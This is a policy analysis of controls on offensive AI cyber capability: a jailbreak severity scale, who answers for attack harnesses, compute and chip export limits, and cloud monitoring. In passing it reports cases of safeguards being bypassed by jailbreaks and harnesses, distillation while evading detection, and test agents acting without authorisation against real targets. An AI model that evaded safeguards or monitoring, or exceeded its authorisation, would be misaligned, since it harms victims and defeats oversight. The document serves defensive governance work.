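The judge of Claude's answers had often mistaken neatly structured refusals for compliance. A government department that refused to buy any model with a failure rate above 30 per cent would have rejected both models without learning that one was far more dangerous than the other.

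The zero is unreliable because one person read each answer once and did not record the individual decisions. When the team had three automated graders apply a published scoring guide, the graders found harm in 1.9 to 11.6 per cent of Claude's answers and 13.6 to 44.0 per cent of GPT-4o's. All three found more harm in GPT-4o's answers, so that ranking is more reliable than either model's percentage. Both models are now out of date, and the team expects the type of error, but not the percentages, to carry over to newer ones.

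### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute behind the June directive was partly about what a jailbreak had added to what attackers could already do. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a common scale for judging this, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Examples of scores |
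|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Highest if the output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Zero if it works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
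| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Highest if it is already public; zero if finding it takes months of specialist work |

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain axis scores zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

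Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have scored high on capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

As Riegler and colleagues describe the draft, the comparison counts only if a public tool produces an equivalent result in an equivalent harness, within a reasonable time and without extra expert help. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any jailbreak by having specialists spend a month building a harness that gets the same result from an old model.

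Amazon's finding in June would probably have scored at or near zero, since Anthropic got less capable models to identify the same vulnerabilities. That result suits the company that drafted the scale, which is a reason to have someone else do the scoring. Riegler and colleagues, whose own measure follows similar logic, consider it unsettled who should govern such a standard.

The scale makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it would make a poor threshold for controlling models because scores could stay near zero while the general danger rose. Google DeepMind's threshold has the same weakness.

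The scale can, however, account for harnesses. Anthropic counts custom harnesses and groups of cooperating agents as jailbreaks if people use them to get around safeguards. The harness that disguised the 2025 espionage campaign would therefore count as a jailbreak, but a harness around an open-weight model with no safeguards would not.

### Who answers for the harness

Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. In their experiment, that was whoever built the harness. They find no clear place for the harness builder in the EU's AI Act, whose main roles are provider, deployer, importer and distributor. A harness builder has not developed the model and may never sell anything. Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model can become its provider, but building a harness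 uses no training compute, and European Commission guidance from July 2025 sets the threshold at roughly a third of the compute used to train the original model.

On another reading, the Act already covers harness builders. A model in a harness is an AI system, and whoever puts an AI system into service is its provider. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider. Riegler and colleagues reply that companies often build harnesses for internal tests, so they may never put them on the market or into service. They add that the rule on modification applies only to an existing high-risk system, and that it is unclear whether a general-purpose model qualifies. They also argue that the duties on companies that build other people's models into their products are light and mostly about information.

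The first reply is the weakest, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A security company that builds a harness for its own testers could well be a provider. The third reply is stronger, because the Act may impose almost no duties on the harness builder even if it counts as a provider. Most of the Act's duties for providers of AI systems apply only to high-risk systems, and the list of high-risk uses does not include hacking tools. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

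Legislators could borrow from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes manufacturers of products with digital elements responsible for the security of the whole product, including components made by others. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over those components, even when they are free software. An equivalent rule for harnesses would require anyone who combines a model with attack tools to find out what the combination can do.

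It would not always be obvious who that is. The developers of Hermes Agent, the free harness in the Zhuhai case, could not have foreseen the system the operator built with it, and the operator, who could have, would probably not have filed an assessment with a regulator. Riegler and colleagues accept that attackers would ignore the duty. They intend it for testers, buyers and companies that publish capability scores or rely on them, so that governments base restrictions on reliable figures.

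More testing would also bring risks. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If a specialist government institute can lose control of a test, a law that made many more companies run such tests would also have to require them to isolate the systems they test properly.

### Attackers who cannot build a good harness

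There is a case for restricting models even if some of a system's offensive capability comes from outside the model. Riegler and colleagues needed five versions of their harness, a good knowledge of flaw types and enough discipline to notice that their software was reading the answers. Most would-be attackers have none of this. With only the small model, they would get the same 0 of 9, so keeping the best models away from them removes most of what they could do.

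Riegler and colleagues answer that policy on offensive AI is aimed at state-linked groups, organised criminals and other persistent attackers, who can build harnesses or pay someone else to build them. And once someone publishes a harness, everyone else can use it.

Their first point is too narrow. The risks listed in the EU's code of practice include making sophisticated attacks easier for newcomers, and Anthropic's cases include a lone activist as well as spies. The second is more persuasive, since the operator in Zhuhai started from a free harness. But that operator succeeded only when working by hand, so a free harness does not yet seem to make up fully for missing skill. Programs like AgentFlow could change that by improving harnesses automatically, though AgentFlow's search for browser flaws took far more computing power than most amateurs have.

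Restricting models can also give defenders more time, as the authors agree, but perhaps not much. Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 30 April, AISI published results for GPT-5.5, which was generally available and scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. AISI suggested that such skills may be a by-product of general progress in reasoning, programming and autonomy. If so, other developers will keep reaching the same level without aiming for it, and restricting one company's model will help defenders only until another company releases a comparable one.

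## Controls on computing power

If AISI is right that hacking skill is a by-product of general progress in AI, a government could try to slow its growth by controlling the data, engineers or computing power (compute) that all the leading models need. Data and know-how spread easily, but compute comes from expensive chips that only a few companies can make.

Laws use compute in two ways. Some set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and place duties on developers whose models exceed it. Others limit access to computing power by requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to certain customers or to the data centres that serve them.

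### Estimating training compute

Engineers estimate the compute needed to train a language model from its number of parameters (another name for its weights), N, and the number of tokens in its training text, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The computing power used in training is counted in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters.

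Training a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens of text therefore reaches 10^26 FLOP (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26). A model with 1.2 billion parameters, the size that Riegler and colleagues ran on a laptop, takes about 7 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens, or about 1,400 times less.

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for each token, so the formula counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high.

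### FLOP thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports its training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk | In force |
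| US diffusion rule, January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, closed models only | The developer needs a licence to export the weights | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 |
| China's draft catalogue, October 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, as one of three alternatives | The developer needs a licence to export the model's core technology | Draft |

When President Biden signed the 2023 order, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so the reporting duty would apply to the next generation of models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the diffusion rule) used the same threshold for an export control. It excluded open-weight models because a licence cannot restrict access to a file that anyone can download.

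A model that crosses the European threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. Its guidance uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the 1.2-billion-parameter model in the example would fall just short of even that figure.

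China's draft has both a compute threshold and a threshold of 2 trillion parameters, and the two can give very different results. For example, a mixture-of-experts model could have 2 trillion parameters but use only 50 billion of them for each token. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would meet the parameter threshold with less than a tenth of the compute needed to meet the compute threshold.

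None of these numbers measures skill at attacking, so a FLOP threshold is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. It is a reasonable way to decide which models to test, because a developer knows the approximate figure before training starts. A hacking test needs a finished model, and AISI's results show that its outcome depends heavily on the budget.

### The case for controlling chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for using compute in regulation. It argues that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated.

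Large training runs are detectable because they need so many chips and so much power. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, if each ran at 40 per cent of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Together they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to sell them, and a buyer cannot copy them like files. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and multiply the total by their speed.

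*Beyond Chips*, a review of export controls by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, reports that American companies accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 per cent. It also reports that the United States, Europe and Japan together produced 89 per cent of the value in the market for chip-making equipment in 2024. A handful of governments could therefore agree on a limit and enforce most of it through a few companies. Sastry and colleagues warned that poorly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

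### What needs a licence

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rules of 2022 and 2023 | In force, but eased in January 2026 | Sending a listed chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company with its headquarters there |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | In force since 19 November | Sending a listed chip to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply large amounts of compute to such companies; also sending one to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient is American |
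| Remote Access Security Act | The House has passed it, the Senate has not | Nothing yet; it would let BIS require licences for remote use itself |

The Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 and extended the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The control list measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The main threshold is 4,800. An Nvidia H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule also considered how fast chips could exchange data with each other, and Nvidia responded by selling a chip with slower connections to China. The 2023 rule dropped that criterion.

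A Chinese company cannot avoid these rules by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance issued on 31 May that the licence requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered.

The controls have been loosened as well as tightened. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses to export certain chips to China, including the H200, with case-by-case review. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) explains that the chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Tang and Tran (2026) list further conditions in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the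 Institute for Security and Technology. For example, shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American users, and the buyer must disclose who will use the chips remotely. They cite an estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year.

Two months later, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required licences worldwide. According to Fudan, the draft would have been least strict with companies buying fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. For purchases of more than 200,000, the host country's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI.

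### Rented chips

A company can also use chips without importing them. BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside its rules, so a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could lawfully rent time on one in another country. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* relies on reports that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, the H200's predecessor. That would increase their total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent.

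The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear power to control such rentals. The Senate version covers access to listed items by the governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It applies only to infrastructure services, in which the customer rents machines and installs its own software. IAPS wants to add platform services, in which the provider also manages the software for training or running a model, because developers could otherwise switch to them. The House version also appears to cover finished software used over the internet, which would let BIS control access to hosted models, the power that Commerce may have lacked in June.

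The November rule instead uses BIS's existing export powers. It applies to data centres that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP in total (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or another listed country. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers a data centre that first serves other customers and later switches to Chinese ones.

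The threshold suits the rule's declared purpose. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS as wanting to stop companies in these countries from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the department's new term for AI.) At 40 per cent of top speed, 760 H200s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP and about one year to reach 10^25. They could train the 1.2-billion-parameter model in three days.

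The rule gives a data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Without one, it will "face future export restrictions". This comes close to licensing the service, but the penalty is still the loss of later chips. The rule apparently leaves Chinese customers free to rent chips in data centres inside the United States, because those chips are not exported. Tang and Tran had warned that conditions on exports would be easier to apply to data centres overseas than to American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap.

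Congress may act on other measures before the Remote Access Security Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, contains three measures on chips. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on the most advanced chips into law. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment and press allies to adopt the same controls. The Chip Security Act covers what happens to chips after they are sold.

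### Location checks

A licence is only useful if the chip stays where the licence allows. The American Action Forum thinks smuggling persists mainly because officials cannot track chips at scale. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location.

One common design for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km from the server. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip seem closer by delaying its reply, because a delay only makes the chip seem farther away.

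Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in. According to Tang and Tran, it seems to work only on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia says that it cannot use the software to switch a chip off. The specialists they consulted described early prototypes as accurate to a few hundred miles, so a check could raise false alarms near a border or miss a chip that had crossed it. They still considered such checks useful for deciding which chips to investigate, especially those that turn up in unexpected countries or stop responding.

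A location check does not show who is using a chip or what for. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and of using other GB300s in Thailand. A location check would have correctly placed the latter chips in Thailand without showing who was using them. Software that monitored the work itself could reveal more, but Tang and Tran's specialists were warier of it because it would also expose the activities of lawful customers.

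### Ways around the limits

A FLOP threshold does not account for a model's harness, and a small model with a good harness can do more than its training compute suggests. The experiment with a 1.2-billion-parameter model is weak support for this objection because conventional tools performed almost all the work. Still, no limit on compute would affect a system like that one.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem for thresholds. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that has continued, a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 could now be made with about 4 × 10^24, which is less than half of the EU's threshold. Legislators can lower the threshold, but it would then cover more and more models that nobody is worried about. Limits on access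 to chips are less affected, because developers with plenty of chips can also use the new algorithms and stay ahead.

Distillation has a similar effect because it lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, switching between methods of access to avoid detection. If so, part of K3's ability came from chips that Moonshot neither owned nor rented.

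Developers and attackers can also use more compute when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies. OpenAI used up to 64 subagents when GPT-6 Astra attacked an operating system, and AgentFlow's search for a better harness used 192 processors for a week. The FLOP thresholds exclude all of this compute. Even if all of AgentFlow's processors had been H200s, they would have reached only a quarter of the threshold in the November rule.

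Customers can stay below an access limit by dividing their work among several providers. Tang and Tran's specialists suggested that if a company could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might have to set the threshold ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to compare behaviour across many accounts, most of them belonging to researchers and ordinary businesses. Splitting up a training run slows it down, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Splitting up a set of attacks causes far less delay, since each agent can work on its own target.

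Smuggling weakens all these limits. Johnson reports that a businesswoman at the company Megaspeed helped broker deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. Chinese factories also make AI chips, though Huawei's share of world capacity is small. Tang and Tran mention reports that Beijing approves some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also buys domestic ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30. They argue that each new American condition gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to domestic chips, and that the United States loses its influence once they switch.

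The American Action Forum compares export controls on computing power with the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, which delayed the bloc but did not stop it. It concludes that export controls can slow China's progress in AI but should not be expected to prevent it.

### Evidence from Moonshot

*Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as approaching the leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing resources. But if Kratsios is right, Moonshot had more compute than it appeared to have, and better compute than the rules allowed it to buy. Kimi K3's performance would then be evidence of weak enforcement, not evidence that compute doesn't matter.

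Nvidia's chief executive at the time disputed the accusation, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). The legal position was also less clear than Kratsios suggested. Buying the servers would have broken the chip rules, but using chips in Thailand remotely may have been lawful in July, before BIS restricted such use.

Within days of the accusation, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips for a successor significantly larger than K3. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that in early November the company was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe. Moonshot would have had little reason to seek more chips if it could replace compute with distillation and better algorithms.

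BIS then announced its rule. That same week, Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two sources cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) puts the likely delay for the two companies at several months or more. The gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to at least 12, and Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which had been due in November, might not appear until 2027.

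The cancelled deal is better evidence than the forecasts. Developers can be wrong about their own schedules, and they have some reason to blame Washington for delays. The rule had also been in force for less than two weeks when the forecasts appeared, and Moonshot may still find chips elsewhere. But the reports are consistent with each other, and they suggest that limits on rented compute can slow a leading developer by months. That delay would give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers could use the next model, but it would not affect the models that Moonshot and Z.ai have already released.

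### The compute an attack needs

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training does. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for an attempt at one of its simulated network attacks. With a trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for each token, an attempt would take up to about 2 × 10^20 FLOP (2 × 10^12 × 10^8), or 1/500,000 of the 10^26 FLOP used to train the model.

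A single server with eight H200s has just enough memory for a model of that size, if each parameter takes one byte. At a tenth of its top speed, the server would finish the attempt in about three days, or much sooner with a mixture-of-experts model. Its TPP is about 127,000, roughly 1 per cent of the threshold in the November rule. The attacker in the hospital example could rent it in state B without anyone needing a licence for the rental.

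Attackers who use a hosted model, like the spies in the 2025 campaign and the operator in Zhuhai, don't need chips of their own. Chip rules may have affected how good those models were, but not whether the attackers could use them.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) says that the case for compute controls depends on industrial-scale computation being concentrated, measurable and controlled by identifiable providers. Training a leading model requires computation on that scale, but a single intrusion does not. Access limits could matter more to a group that wanted to attack hundreds of targets at once. On the same assumptions, 760 H200s would complete about 30 of AISI's attempts a day, so the November threshold would limit what a state-backed company that had to stay below it could do with rented American chips, though the limit would be fairly high.

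The Remote Access Security Act could go further. IAPS notes that the Senate bill lists running an offensive cyber operation as an example of harmful remote access, and BIS could in principle use the new power to require a licence for renting even one server. However, the bill covers only people and companies linked to the listed countries, so it would not cover a gang based elsewhere. For everyone else, the cloud company would have to identify the customer before it could know whether the rental needed a licence.

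## Controls on model access, cloud services and hosting

Cloud companies often know very little about their customers, and an attacker can easily supply the details they normally ask for. In 2021, the US Commerce Department asked what information providers collected before opening an account. The replies showed no common standard, though companies normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

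Most AI-run attacks depend on several companies, each of which sees a different part of the operation.

| Layer | What the company can usually see | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | The instructions, the model's answers, and whatever the harness sends back from the victim's network | The account or API key |
| Cloud platform that resells the model | Who pays and how much they use | The customer's access to the model |
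| Cloud or hosting company that rents out servers | Who pays, which machines they rent and where the traffic goes, but not the contents of encrypted disks | The servers |
| Network operators that connect the host | Addresses and volumes of traffic | The host's connection to the internet |

The model's developer sees the most of an attack, because the harness has to send the model the result of each step before the model can select the next one. But the developer sees nothing if the attacker uses a model made by someone else. Network operators see very little of an attack, though every remote attack has to cross somebody's network.

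### Restricted release

The developer of a hosted model can choose who uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to members of its defensive programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use of the model.

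By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

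In the same announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to offer these capabilities to everyone, but admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to do so. Within ten days, Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards.

OpenAI admits many more people. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, and in April *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Customers who pass the checks get fewer refusals when they use OpenAI's ordinary models for security work. Those in the highest tiers can also use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra in September but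 at first limited the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Anthropic chose organisations by how much damage a flaw in their software could do, while OpenAI mainly checks who its applicants are. Anthropic's method probably keeps attackers out better, because a large company such as JPMorganChase is hard to impersonate, but it also excludes almost every defender. OpenAI's method gives access to small security firms and independent researchers, but is more likely to admit someone who passes the checks and intends to misuse the model.

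In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. GPT-5.5 had already roughly matched it in AISI's tests within weeks. Even a short head start helps if defenders use it to fix flaws, but Anthropic reports that its partners now find flaws with the model faster than they can verify, disclose and repair them. An unrepaired flaw is as dangerous as it was before it was found, and arguably more dangerous once it is on a list that someone could steal.

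### Account monitoring

A provider can monitor customers' activity after giving them access. Classifiers screen individual requests, and investigators look for suspicious patterns across several accounts over days or weeks. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign this way.

Attackers are hard to pick out because they are rare among customers. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a monitoring system flags 99 per cent of attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Out of a million accounts, it would flag about 10 attackers and 1,000 innocent customers. The figures are invented, but any provider with millions of users faces some version of this problem. The provider cannot simply ban every flagged account, so people have to investigate while the attack continues. Anthropic's investigation in 2025 took ten days.

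Many of the innocent customers who come under suspicion would be penetration testers and other defenders, because their work looks most like an attack. Vetting customers helps because a provider that already knows a customer tests networks for a living can spend its time investigating accounts it cannot explain.

Providers find some customers harder to monitor. Companies with confidential data often ask for "zero data retention", under which the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. Others reach the model through another company's cloud platform, where OpenAI says it may have less direct sight of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. OpenAI warns that it may limit access to its more permissive models in both situations. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through three outside cloud platforms, but it had chosen the customers itself, so it had less need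 to identify them.

After a provider bans an account, the attacker is still free to open another, switch to a different provider or steal an API key. But each of these takes some effort, and an agent that loses access to its model in the middle of an intrusion may leave behind tools and traces that the victim can find.

### Testing and early access under the June 2026 order

Developers' own checks depend on their judgement. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to add a government check by developing a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered.

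The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and officials can help select those partners. This access would come before even a restricted release like Glasswing. Just Security, a national security law forum, notes that the order does not expressly state what the access is for. Press reports suggest that officials would use the time to find and deal with vulnerabilities before the public release.

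The White House met the deadline but did not publish the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework was unclassified but the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models it covered.

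A developer that knew the test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. These risks are a reason to keep the test questions secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the procedure secret. A small developer that never saw the draft cannot tell from public documents what officials would expect of it.

The order expressly rules out using this scheme as authority for a compulsory licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* nevertheless argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, sent ten days after Trump signed the order, partly supports that argument. Companies remain legally free to refuse, but the letter gave them good reason to think that refusing could hurt their business.

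The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while cleared officials still make the final decision. These centres do not rely on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

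### Withholding a discovery

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to what the models had found and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

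A provider can close an account it should not have opened, but it cannot take back a mathematical idea once it has disclosed it. Keeping the idea secret works only until somebody else discovers it. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, and both note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Withholding the details therefore gives others an unknown amount of time to replace the weak systems, and it helps only if they do so. They can switch to the post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers and which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

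Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. According to the statement, cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. The safeguards could therefore block legitimate researchers as well as spies. Vetted access could solve this problem if cryptographers can get it.

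### Customer identification for cloud accounts

In its January 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security described how foreign attackers rent American servers and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, so a court order served on the American company may reveal only the reseller's name.

The proposal would have imposed several duties:

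- American cloud companies would verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.
- They would report to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that might be able to assist in cyber attacks.
- On the department's orders, they would restrict or refuse accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in countries with many attackers.

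Companies with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

The draft rule's definition of a dangerous model was unusually relevant to offensive AI because it covered models that could help to find vulnerabilities, choose targets or control an operation remotely. But the rule would have required a report only when someone trained such a model, which few attackers do. An attacker who rented a server to run an already trained model would have faced only the identity check.

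That check would have applied to foreigners, but a company has to check everyone to know who is foreign, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

The proposal has not become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal's reports on AI training and duties for resellers came from President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The basic identity check rests on an order that Trump signed in January 2021. A presidential notice of March 2026, on govinfo, still cites that order among the measures against foreign cyber attacks. The department could therefore probably finish the identity rule without new legislation, but it would need a new legal basis for the reports on AI.

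Cloud and hosting companies opposed the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, told the department that its definition of the services covered had no coherent scope and that it had ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. A company that sells through a reseller may never deal with the final customer, but the department had concluded from this that someone must be made responsible for finding out who that customer is. The association wanted the industry to develop its own programmes against abuse first. That might suit the large cloud companies, which already employ investigators, but it would do little about resellers that would rather not know who their customers are.

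### Action against hosts that shelter attackers

"Bulletproof" hosting companies make money by renting servers to criminals, preferring not to know who they are and ignoring complaints from victims and police. Requiring hosts to identify their customers does little to stop companies that want criminal customers, so governments try to put these companies out of business.

Governments can seize servers in cooperative countries. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian host whose customers included ransomware gangs, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline the same week. Where police cannot seize the servers, sanctions can still bar banks, suppliers and network operators from dealing with the owner.

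The case of Aeza Group, a hosting company based in St Petersburg, shows how long sanctions can take to work. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Aeza on 1 July 2025 for renting servers to ransomware and password-stealing gangs. According to the security company Silent Push, blocks of Aeza's internet addresses began moving 19 days later, on 20 July, to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The Treasury called Hypercore a front for Aeza and imposed sanctions on it on 19 November, four months after the move began.

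Those dates measure the host's recovery but provide little information about its customers' victims. An older case has better data. In November 2008 two network operators disconnected McColo, a Californian host that controlled much of the world's junk email. Global volumes fell by more than half almost overnight and took about four months to return to their former level. The spammers had to find new hosts and rebuild their networks by hand. An agent that can rent and set up servers by itself could shorten that delay considerably if its operators keep copies of its files elsewhere.

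### Identifiers for agents

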